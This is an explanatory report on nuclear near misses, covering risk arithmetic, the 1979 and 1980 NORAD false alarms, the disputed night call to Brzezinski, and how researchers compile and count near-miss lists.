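# Near misses in nuclear and AI-enabled military systems, and what surviving them proves

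## What a near miss is and why it can be read two ways

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The years since then include faulty warnings of attack, crashed bombers, lost weapons and confrontations in which leaders discussed nuclear strikes. None of these events ended in nuclear use, and historians, engineers and strategists disagree about what that proves. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, describes a common view in nuclear-armed countries that the long run of non-use vindicates nuclear deterrence. The report argues that the world has instead been lucky. The same question now arises for armed forces that use artificial intelligence (AI) in warning, intelligence and targeting, where the record is much shorter.

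A near miss is an event that could have led to a given harm, here nuclear use or armed conflict, but did not. Not every malfunction qualifies. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the LHC particle collider experiments, distinguishes an anomaly, which is any departure from expected behaviour, from a near miss, in which a protective device, a person or some other circumstance narrowly averted the harm. Medicine has had trouble making this distinction. According to *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, the World Health Organization's scheme cannot separate incidents that never carried a risk from those in which someone stepped in just in time. A standard nuclear example is the night in September 1983 when the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false.

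Petrov's case was also a false alarm, a warning of an attack that is not taking place. American warning computers produced false alarms in 1979 and 1980. A false alarm does not necessarily bring war closer. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to residents' phones, but the warning did not come from the sensors that American nuclear forces rely on.

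A nuclear weapon accident is an unintended event involving a weapon, such as a crash, a fire or a loss, whether or not it creates a risk of war. In 1980 a technician at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that pierced a fuel tank. The fuel later exploded and threw the warhead out of the silo. The accident endangered people nearby, but it was less likely to start a war, because someone would first have had to mistake a detonation for an attack. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) makes the same distinction. It defines nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, and excludes accidental detonations unless they cause such an attack.

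Finally, a crisis is a confrontation between states in which both see a raised chance of war. It does not require a malfunction. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* recounts that during the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy received a briefing on a plan for a nuclear first strike on Soviet forces and then asked operational questions about it. These categories overlap, which matters because a false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis than in a quiet month.

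### From a sensor reading to a launch

States hide much of how their warning and launch procedures work, and Bennett counts this secrecy among the main obstacles to studying near misses. This outline follows the American procedures, which are the best known publicly.

Satellites pick up the heat of a rising missile's engines soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Officers at a warning centre check whether the sensor is working, whether a sensor of a different physical type shows the same thing, and whether an attack makes sense given other events. If they cannot dismiss the warning, they call senior commanders into a conference. If the commanders cannot dismiss it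 either, they bring in the political leader. In the United States the president alone decides whether to launch, and may have only minutes to do so. The order goes out as a short coded message. Crews at missile bases, in submarines and in bombers check the codes. More than one person must act to launch a weapon, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile once it is in flight.

Anything that can stop this sequence after it has begun is a barrier, such as a second radar, a rule that requires two kinds of sensor to agree, a general's scepticism or a leader's refusal. There is less protection against a false alarm than the number of stages suggests, because sensors, assessors and commanders test whether an attack is real, while the codes test only whether the order is genuine. If a president believes a false warning and gives the order, the codes will match, and the crew at a missile base will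 have little means of knowing that there is no attack.

Time is also a barrier, because a false attack produces no explosions and a leader who can wait half an hour will find out. Waiting is hard for a leader who expects to lose most of the country's weapons if the attack is real, so some states keep forces ready to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land. According to Baum and colleagues, high alert is thought to strengthen deterrence and so make a deliberate attack less likely, but it makes an accidental launch more likely. Which alert level is safer depends on the relative size of those two probabilities, and nobody has measured either.

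Their paper also gives a simple model of the leader's decision. A state's inclination to use nuclear weapons rises with tension and perceived threat, and the state launches when that inclination crosses a threshold. The threshold depends on its leaders' attitudes, norms against nuclear use and the other weapons available. A false alarm raises inclination on one side only, so one government believes its situation is desperate while the other notices nothing unusual. If a crisis has already brought inclination close to the threshold, a smaller increase is enough to cause a launch.

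### Rate and closeness

It helps to split the risk into two parts:

yearly risk = rate of initiating events × closeness

An initiating event is the fault, error or confrontation that starts a possible path to the harm. Its rate is the number of such events per year. Closeness is the conditional probability of the harm once the initiating event has occurred, which is the chance that every remaining barrier fails. Most of the difficulty comes from the condition.

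An invented example shows why. Suppose that two serious false alarms happen every year and that three barriers stand between each alarm and a launch: the assessors, the commanders and the leader. If each barrier fails one time in ten, regardless of what the others do, closeness is 1 in 1,000 and the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent. Now suppose the assessors still fail one time in ten, but when they do, the commanders and the leader each go along with them half the time because they all see the same misleading information. Closeness becomes 1 in 40 and the yearly risk about 5 per cent. Over eighty years at constant rates, with the same number of false alarms and barriers, the chance of at least one launch is about 15 per cent if the barriers are independent and about 98 per cent if they are linked.

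The real total is a sum of many such products, since a computer fault, a bomber crash and a naval clash each have their own rate and closeness. Baum and colleagues break the problem into 14 scenarios, which differ in whether a state intends to strike first, whether a conventional war or a crisis comes beforehand, whether escalation is deliberate, and whether a false alarm or a stray detonation plays a part. They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war, but they did not estimate a probability. That would have required estimating how close each incident came to nuclear war, and experts disagree widely about this. Lewis and her co-authors hold that many incidents came quite close, while the French strategist Bruno Tertrais holds that none has done so since the Second World War.

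The rate is also hard to measure. Bennett points out that the people involved in a near miss have reasons to underreport it and sometimes to exaggerate it. Some people who nearly caused one, he adds, presumably never knew. He treats the public list as a lower bound.

### Bad news and good news in one event

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) described the general problem well before anyone had good nuclear data. Organisations learn from experience, but some events are so rare that there is little to learn from. Members must still turn a few odd events into a history they can agree on, and that history may be inaccurate. The paper discusses two ways of coping, studying the rare event in much richer detail and simulating the experience that history did not supply, but neither guarantees valid knowledge. Bennett's case studies are an example of the first,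 and a scenario model such as Baum's is closer to the second.

Aviation shows how one set of facts can support two lessons. A Georgetown University account of airline safety research cites a month of surveillance data from four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but at John F. Kennedy airport aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 8 times in 148,883 interactions, or roughly once in 18,600. One manager will conclude that the system works because nobody crashed, and another that the airport has a problem that will some day kill people.

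Both are partly right, because a near miss bears on both parts of the risk. It is bad news about the rate, because an initiating event happened and such events are probably more common than previously assumed. It may be good news about closeness, the chance that the barriers fail once such an event occurs, because the barriers faced a real test and at least one of them held. The two effects can nearly cancel. For example, an analyst might think it equally likely that initiating events come once a year or once in ten years, and equally likely that the barriers fail half the time or one time in a hundred. The next year there is exactly one initiating event, and the barriers hold. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, her estimate of the rate rises from 0.55 to 0.82 events a year and her estimate of closeness falls from 25.5 to 17.4 per cent.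 Her estimate of the yearly risk barely changes, from 14.0 to 14.3 per cent.

The same near miss would have been only good news if she had already known that such events happen once a year, and only bad news if she had known how close they come to disaster but not how often they happen. Two careful people can therefore revise their estimates of the risk in opposite directions after the same event, because they were uncertain about different things. Sandman (2015), in *Warning, or False Alarm*, hypothesises that something similar happens in workplaces, where people who know that a behaviour often causes accidents take a near miss as a warning, and people who do not know how dangerous it is take it as evidence that the risk is low. Some readings are wrong whatever one knew beforehand. The shorter version of his column published by AIHA, the American industrial hygienists' association, describes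 two forms of the gambler's fallacy: the belief that a run of near misses makes an accident overdue, and the belief that the run will continue.

Whether a near miss is reassuring also depends on what prevented the accident. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics sorts near collisions in the air on this basis. In critical cases, usually with less than 100 feet between the aircraft, only chance prevented a crash. In a second class, a collision was probable unless a pilot acted. In a third, the aircraft's directions and altitudes made a collision improbable whatever the pilots did. The last class holds cases with too little evidence to decide. A near miss shows that a barrier worked if a pilot swerved in time, but not if the aircraft missed each other by chance, because every barrier had already failed. Many nuclear incidents can't yet be classified this way because there is too little evidence.

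An airline regulator can settle much of this by counting, because flying produces enough near misses and accidents to show how often one leads to the other. Nobody can do this for nuclear war. The forum essay *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* instead assumes that about one near miss in a hundred becomes a catastrophe. It estimates that there is about one near miss a year, counting epidemics and passing asteroids as well as threats of war, which gives a risk of catastrophe of about 1 per cent a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate depends on the assumed ratio, which is what people disagree about.

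### Deterrence, crisis stability and not having failed yet

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. A nuclear-armed state deters attack by convincing its rivals that enough of its weapons would survive to destroy them in return. If this works, it lowers the rate of one kind of initiating event, the deliberate challenge, and gives a leader in a confrontation a strong reason to hold back. It does not lower the rate of sensor faults, because they are not deliberate. Where the threat of retaliation depends on forces that can launch within minutes, deterrence also leaves people less time to discover a fault.

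Crisis stability is a narrower condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first, so fear and error are less likely to start a war. If a first strike could disarm the opponent, each government has to worry that the other will strike out of fear, and a doubtful warning becomes a reason to hurry. A government has more time to wait if neither side could disarm the other. Bennett lists crisis instability as one of five paths to deliberate nuclear use, and he thinks the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, and between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2002, followed it to some degree. He doubts that either side could have disarmed the other in any of them. Secrecy about their storage and possible launch sites protected India and Pakistan more than the size of their arsenals did, so better surveillance could remove that protection even if the number of weapons stayed the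 same.

In the sense that matters for near misses, a stable system absorbs disturbances. When something goes wrong, its barriers and the incentives of the people in it return it to normal, and they would do so again under somewhat worse conditions. A system that has merely not failed yet may have none of these properties. In the invented example with independent barriers, the yearly risk of a launch is 0.2 per cent, and the world gets through eighty years without one about 85 times in 100. To an outside observer, those decades would look the same if the yearly risk were zero.

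Washington's Reagan National airport appeared safe until January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided, killing 67 people. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls*, a training firm's blog post and so a modest source, reports that the helicopter route ran 75 feet below the approach path to one runway and that pilots and controllers had warned of the danger for years. Each safe flight improved the airport's record without increasing the distance between the two routes.

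To tell the two conditions apart, an analyst has to examine which barrier held in each near miss and why. If a second sensor contradicts a faulty one and the duty crew follows procedure and stands down, that is evidence that the system works as designed. Less reassuringly, Lewis and Pelopidas report that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Their intervention was also a barrier that worked, but no one designed it, and its strength depends on who happens to be on duty.

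## How armed forces record nuclear accidents and false alarms

To learn which barrier held in a near miss, an analyst has to start with what the armed forces recorded at the time. American forces have one system for reporting events involving a weapon and another for handling warnings of a missile attack. Neither was designed to measure how close an event came to disaster, and both miss some of the most important events.

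### Events that involve a weapon

American forces attach code words to reports of nuclear accidents, among them Nucflash, Broken Arrow, Empty Quiver, Bent Spear and Dull Sword. The public rules for classifying an event use plainer terms. The Department of Defense's *DoD Response to U.S. Nuclear Weapon Incidents* (2010), an instruction that the department amended in 2018, defines a nuclear weapon accident as an unexpected event that has an accidental cause, involves an American nuclear weapon or nuclear component, and results in at least one of the following:

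- an error in assembly, testing, loading or transport, or a malfunction, that could set off part of the arming or firing sequence, change the explosive yield substantially or make the weapon more likely to be a dud;
- an accidental or unauthorised launch, firing or use of a nuclear-capable system, by American forces or by allies they support, that could create a risk of war;
- the loss or destruction of a weapon or component, including one that a crew jettisons;
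- an explosion, a nuclear detonation or radioactive contamination, or a greater chance of one;
- the burning or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon or component;
- a danger to the public, actual or implied;
- damage to a weapon, component or facility from natural causes or an unfavourable environment.

The same instruction defines a nuclear weapon incident as either one of these accidents or a deliberate hostile event involving a weapon, facility or component. The term is therefore broader than "accident", though it sounds milder. Among the accident entries, only the one on launches mentions war. The rest concern the weapon and the people near it, and a false warning of attack fits none of the entries.

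The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) has almost the same list as the instruction, but it covers events that may have these results, not just events that do. The difference could matter if a crew nearly dropped a warhead. However, several entries already include mere possibilities, so the two documents probably agree on most real cases.

The service that holds the weapon must report an incident immediately, by the fastest means available, to the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, then immediately notifies the Secretary of Defense and the White House Situation Room through the centre's duty director. The centre also convenes a conference call, alerts the services' operations centres and passes on orders to response teams. Everyone treats the event as a hostile act until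 someone proves otherwise, so the first label is deliberately pessimistic. A final written report goes to the Secretary of Defense within 30 days after the investigation ends.

In 2007 the Air Force accidentally moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base to Barksdale Air Force Base. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive at George Washington University, counts this among the American nuclear incidents that have received the most attention, ahead of any false warning. Under the instruction for classifying such incidents, an officer would have to decide whether the mistake could have, for example, set off part of the arming sequence or endangered the public. The officer would not have to work out how many locks, guards and checks still stood between the missiles and a detonation, or how likely all of them were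 to fail. A transport error that left five barriers in place can therefore be classified the same way as one that left a single barrier.

The department does estimate such probabilities, but before anything has gone wrong. Under the safety manual, a weapon is one-point safe if detonating its high explosive at any single point has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT. The manual also provides for an analysis of the malfunctions, natural events and human errors that could end in an accidental launch. Unlike the accident categories, these studies deal with barriers, and an analyst would need both to say how close a given accident came.

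Nucflash is the code word that bears most directly on war. Under White House rules of the late 1970s, an American or Soviet report of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained missile launch or nuclear detonation led to a Nucflash conference call that included the president's national security adviser. The two governments had agreed on Nucflash messages in a protocol signed in September 1976, which took effect in March 1977. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the protocol updated a 1971 revision of the hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow, and it apparently stayed secret until the Jimmy Carter Presidential Library released it in 2013. The Pentagon's 2010 instruction still cites a 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war as a reason to report accidental launches immediately.

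### The three warning conferences

Warnings of a missile attack go through a separate procedure. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described it to the Senate Armed Services Committee after two false alarms three days apart in June 1980. Hart, a Democrat, and Goldwater, a Republican, were both senators on the committee.

Four command posts shared the work. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, received data from every sensor. It sent its analysis to the other three: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which kept bombers on alert; the NMCC; and an alternate centre in Maryland. These three also received data directly from the satellites and from the newer radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, but they relied entirely on NORAD for information from the other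 radars.

When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts could hold up to three kinds of conference. Duty officers held a Missile Display Conference to decide whether a detection meant anything. Many detections were harmless, because other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat similar to a rocket engine's. The officers also held routine conferences when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who could order preliminary steps to protect the forces. A Missile Attack Conference would bring in the president.

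| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack Conference | 0 | 0 |

In the first half of 1980 the posts held about twelve routine conferences a day, up from about four in 1979, and looked into a possible threat every two or three days. A more sensitive satellite or a busier schedule of sensor changes would produce more conferences even if Soviet behaviour stayed the same, so the increase does not show that war had become more likely.

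The four Threat Assessment Conferences had different causes. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that the "fan" of one missile's track, the area it might reach, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. On 3 October 1979 a radar misread an object in space. On 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 NORAD's equipment showed missiles that did not exist. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, describes an earlier conference on 21 June 1978 that lasted from 4:42 to 4:49 p.m. and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in a radar system. He wrote that an attack had looked very unlikely from the beginning because that radar came late in the warning sequence.

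All 3,703 routine conferences came from harmless events, either something a sensor had picked up or a change to the sensors. Before June 1980, nobody kept a record of faults inside the computers and communications equipment. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that such faults produced false information perhaps two or three times a year. The Air Force therefore had only an estimate from memory of how often the more dangerous kind of initiating event occurred, since both of the alarms with no physical object behind them started inside the system.

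### Four false alarms

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the NMCC telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and put him into a Threat Assessment Conference. Odom (1979) described the incident to Brzezinski later that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. One of three West Coast radars had reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer should technically have started a Nucflash conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered doing so but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater attribute the report to a rocket body in low orbit, close to re-entry, that the radar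 at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had picked up. Neither account mentions any movement of forces.

The warning went no higher that night because the other radars reported nothing and time passed. The procedure itself would have sent it higher. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. A few weeks earlier, a different radar had also reported a track with high confidence. It had detected a real object, but the object was another piece of falling debris. People listening to a conference call at four in the morning could easily mistake high confidence that a radar has detected an object for high confidence that the object is a weapon.

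Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's displays showed a much larger attack. Unlike earlier false warnings, this one had the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015). Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the event to Carter in a memo, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski on 21 November in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A test scenario had got into the live display. NORAD's operators did not immediately recognise the attack as false and began the procedures for a mass raid, and the NMCC convened a Threat Assessment Conference.

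Within a minute, officers at SAC and the NMCC saw that something was wrong, because the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way while the satellites and radars were working normally and detected nothing. According to Brown, the conference rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then ten fighters had taken off or were about to. So had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

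Accounts differ on how far the forces reacted. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went to a higher level of alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, also says that bomber and missile forces were on full alert. According to a later collection from the National Security Archive, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with a rejection in under six minutes. Brown had the best access and wrote within two weeks, but he was also answerable for the system and was giving the president reassuring points for Congress and the press. On the evidence so far, both the duration of the alarm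 and the reaction of the nuclear forces remain uncertain.

A smaller false alarm on 28 May preceded those of June 1980. SAC's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and the alternate centre's display briefly showed 9,000. Nobody convened a conference, but NORAD started a technical investigation. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the following week from several official accounts, which do not always match.

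At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of a launch. Two minutes after the first reading, SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD then reported that no sensor had detected anything, SAC's display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

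At 2:31 the display at SAC again showed incoming missiles, this time 2,020 land-based ones. Six minutes later the NMCC's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The NMCC convened a Missile Display Conference at 2:39 and raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference at 2:49. In response, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours. NORAD formally determined at 2:54 that there was no attack. The conference ended three minutes later, and SAC stood down at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first reading.

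Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the warning data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The formal process still ran for half an hour. Hart and Goldwater explain the escalation to a Threat Assessment Conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction finds this explanation too generous. NORAD had already assessed the information as false at 2:40, nine minutes before the escalation, and the reconstruction finds no good reason why the episode could not have ended much earlier.

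NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. NORAD's July 1980 talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, reports that SAC's screens showed about 2,000 land-based missiles and that SAC sounded its alert two minutes later. Crews went to their aircraft and started their engines for the second time in four days. NORAD gave its formal denial about three and a half minutes after the first display, and the Missile Display Conference ended almost at once. SAC took another 13 minutes to cancel its own alert, even though everyone involved had reason to know that the system had produced false numbers that week. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), confirms that the alarm did not reach the level of a Threat Assessment Conference and that the president's airborne command post did not move.

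Investigators traced the June alarms to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that its lines were open, using the same format it would have used for a real attack, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. This explains the reports of 2, 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles, but not the 9,000 reported on 28 May or the 6 that the NMCC saw on 6 June. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

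### The night call to Brzezinski

In the best-known story about these alarms, a warning came within a minute of reaching President Carter. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, published the story in his memoirs as Brzezinski had told it to him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles, then called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no attack.

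The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this incident to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The details don't fully match either date. The test scenario and the figure of more than 200 missiles match November, but the hour matches June, and the faulty chip appears to have produced a number like 2,200.

Odom's own notes cast doubt on the story that he woke Brzezinski three times in one night. After the October alarm, he wrote to Brzezinski that they could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line instantly, which shows that they had not done so. After the alarm of 3 June he wrote, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". He would probably not have written that to someone he had woken three times that night. Brzezinski (1980) recorded on 5 June that Carter had seen a fact sheet about the incident that morning, two days after it happened. The White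 House rules also make the story less likely, because a Threat Assessment Conference brought in a communications duty officer but did not require a call to the national security adviser.

Odom could still have made a private call, which would not appear in the conference records. Brzezinski may also have merged two or three alarms in memory, or Gates may have merged them in retelling the story. If the story is wrong, these documents show no false alarm going higher than the Threat Assessment Conference, which did not involve the president.

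### What an official label leaves out

Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses Hart and Goldwater's finding that nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference to argue that claims of a near miss in 1979 and 1980 are greatly exaggerated. Huessy, a defence consultant who supports keeping America's land-based missiles, was answering the former Defense Secretary William Perry, who wants to retire them partly because of false alarms. He adds that in nearly forty years of seminars he has spoken to no one who knew of a conference that asked a president to consider using a nuclear weapon. He also argues that American forces could ride out an attack before responding, so a false warning would not force a quick decision.

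The two senators reached a similar judgement, writing that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had correctly assessed the machines' errors. The finding about the Missile Attack Conference is real evidence that, up to October 1980, no false alarm had tested the last human barrier, the president's own decision, by the official route. For the years since, Huessy has only the memories of people he has talked to.

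His inference that a higher-level conference means a closer call is weaker. Officers decide whether to move up a level, and their decisions did not always match the danger. In October 1979 a duty officer held back a warning that should have gone higher under the rules. In June 1980 another officer sent a warning higher after every command post had stopped believing it. Ranking the two nights by what the rules required would give a different order from ranking them by what the officers did, and neither ranking would show how likely the remaining barriers were to fail.

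SAC also acted outside the conferences. Its duty controller could send crews to their aircraft on his own authority, and on 3 June he did so twelve minutes before anyone convened a conference. Hart and Goldwater defend the order as prudent because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and would need many further orders before they could attack. That defence is reasonable, but the table of conferences omits the bombers with their engines running. It also omits the events of 28 May, when the display at one post showed 9,000 missiles.

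Labels for the causes can mislead as well. The Pentagon told newspapers that someone had loaded the wrong tape on 9 November, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Software simulating a Soviet attack had been running in a test of NORAD's computers and had moved into the live display for unexplained reasons. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD staff had recognised the danger of testing on the live machine and asked for a separate computer, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. "Wrong tape" suggests that a careless operator was at fault and that operators need supervision, whereas the refused request puts responsibility with the superiors and calls for a different remedy.

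Officials also disagreed about which of the two lessons to take from the November alarm. Brown told the president that it gave "considerable reassurance", because the checks had worked under severe stress. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser on Soviet affairs at the State Department, wrote that month that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Both could be right, since Brown was judging how close this alarm came to disaster and Shulman was judging how often false alarms happened.

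The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter five days after the alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. Washington called his message inaccurate and unacceptable and insisted that its forces were under reliable control. It is still unclear whether Soviet sensors detected the American reaction or Moscow learned of it only from the newspapers. In June 1980 journalists asked a Pentagon official whether an American alert on a false warning could set off a Soviet alert. He would not rule it out, but said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

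Nearly everything in this account comes from American documents, many of them released decades later through freedom-of-information requests and the Carter library. Far fewer Soviet records are available to outsiders. During the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that under certain conditions would have let a few officers in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike if they had lost contact with their leaders. The National Security Archive notes that we can learn how it evolved only if Russia declassifies its records. When a list of near misses includes more incidents from the United States than from its rivals, the difference may therefore reflect access to archives as much as how often each country's warning systems failed.

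## How researchers decide which events count as near misses

Official categories do not measure closeness, so researchers have made their own lists. Lewis and Pelopidas list 13 cases, Bruno Tertrais reviews 37, and Baum and colleagues collect 60. The lists differ in length mostly because the researchers had different rules for what to include, which followed from what they wanted to find out. New discoveries explain little of the difference, since Baum's group drew on both of the shorter lists.

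### What gets onto a list

Lewis and Pelopidas include an event if someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and a misjudgement or misperception nearly led to their use. They wanted to study human judgement, especially that of people who break protocol to stop a launch. Their rule leaves out weapon accidents such as the one at Damascus, Arkansas. It also leaves out the siege of Dien Bien Phu in 1954, when the United States may have considered transferring nuclear weapons to the French. They exclude the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they think deliberate hedging by both sides drove it.

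This rule is hard to apply consistently. The report gives "conflict escalation" as the only cause for the cases involving British forces in the Cuban missile crisis, Israel in the war of 1973, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2001–02, but that would describe Berlin equally well. The rule also partly determines the conclusion, because an event qualifies only if nuclear use nearly occurred. The 13 cases therefore cannot show how many alarming events turned out to be harmless.

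Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examines whether events that others have called nuclear crises or close calls really were. His 37 episodes include 12 technical incidents, although an AI-generated abstract of the article counts the two groups separately, which would make 49. According to that abstract, Tertrais finds that incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and that the people in charge were, with rare exceptions, prudent. Guilhaudis (2024) reports the same conclusion, that the world was never really on the brink, in *Note de lecture. Bruno Tertrais, Pax Atomica ?*, a review of a later book that reuses the 2017 study.

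Many alleged near misses look distant, as expected, because any pool of allegations will include weak ones. But Tertrais's claim also covers the strongest cases, and there it contradicts the Chatham House report. Elsewhere, the two sides are partly addressing different questions. Tertrais judges only how close the cases were, while Lewis and Pelopidas also assess risk, which they define as probability multiplied by consequence. They call the nuclear risk high because the probability is above zero and the consequences are enormous. By that definition, the risk could be high even if all 13 cases had been fairly distant.

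Baum and colleagues have the loosest rule. They include incidents that may have threatened to become nuclear war, because they want historical material for each of the 14 scenarios in their model. Sorted by route to war, their list looks like this:

| Route to nuclear war | Scenarios | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate escalation of a war or crisis | 3 | 29 |
| Inadvertent escalation of a war or crisis | 3 | 5 |
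| Accidental, unauthorised or terrorist detonation that a state mistakes for an attack | 4 | 11 |
| False alarm | 4 | 15 |

Almost half the entries are therefore wars and crises in which leaders made threats, drew up plans or moved forces, whether or not anything malfunctioned. They include President Trump's remark in January 2018 about his "nuclear button". One of the 60 entries is the Second World War, in which nuclear weapons were used, so at most 59 are near misses. Another is the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that does not exist. Baum's group does not claim that all of these came close to nuclear war.

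Other catalogues divide the events differently. Bennett separates 12 cases in which leaders used or considered using nuclear weapons from 13 close calls with an accidental or unauthorised detonation. An older survey by Leitenberg (1995) sorts events by what governments did: alerts, special deployments, deliberations, gestures and verbal threats. A false alarm that officers dismissed inside a warning centre has no obvious place under those headings, because the government took no action.

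### Splitting, doubtful stories and miscoding

Authors who agree on which crises matter can still count them differently. Three of the Chatham House cases come from October 1962: the Soviet deployment to Cuba, the alert of British nuclear forces, and the events of 27 October, known as Black Saturday. The list by Baum and colleagues has five from the same month: the crisis as a whole, a bear that set off an intruder alarm, a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo, a disputed launch order on Okinawa, and a satellite that radar operators mistook for a missile heading to Florida. The 1973 war appears once in the Chatham House report but twice in the Baum list, once for Israeli actions and once for American ones. Chatham House's own total also varies slightly, as the title of the web version, *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016), has one case fewer than the report.

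Splitting one crisis into several entries matters because events in the same fortnight are not independent. The tension that made the submarine's captain more likely to believe a war had begun also affected the radar operators. Five entries from one crisis therefore provide less information about how often near misses happen than five entries from five quiet years.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with stories that may not be true. Baum's group includes them and explains the doubts. It lists President Truman's claim that he forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with a nuclear ultimatum, but notes that later research found no evidence of one. Another entry concerns a Soviet submarine in the Indo-Pakistani war of 1971. Reports that it carried nuclear weapons probably arose because people misunderstood the term "nuclear submarine". Leitenberg puts two alleged cases, Israel in 1973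 and Pakistan in 1991, under a separate heading. Lewis and Pelopidas tried to find several sources for everything, but concede that many of their cases are less well documented than they wanted.

Threats are probably the easiest category to overcount. Perkovich (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment and the Nautilus Institute, disputes a count of 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between 2022 and 2024. Such a total depends on whether a speech reminding listeners that Russia has nuclear weapons counts as a threat. Leitenberg separates direct threats, generic threats and innuendo, which at least lets readers exclude the vaguer ones.

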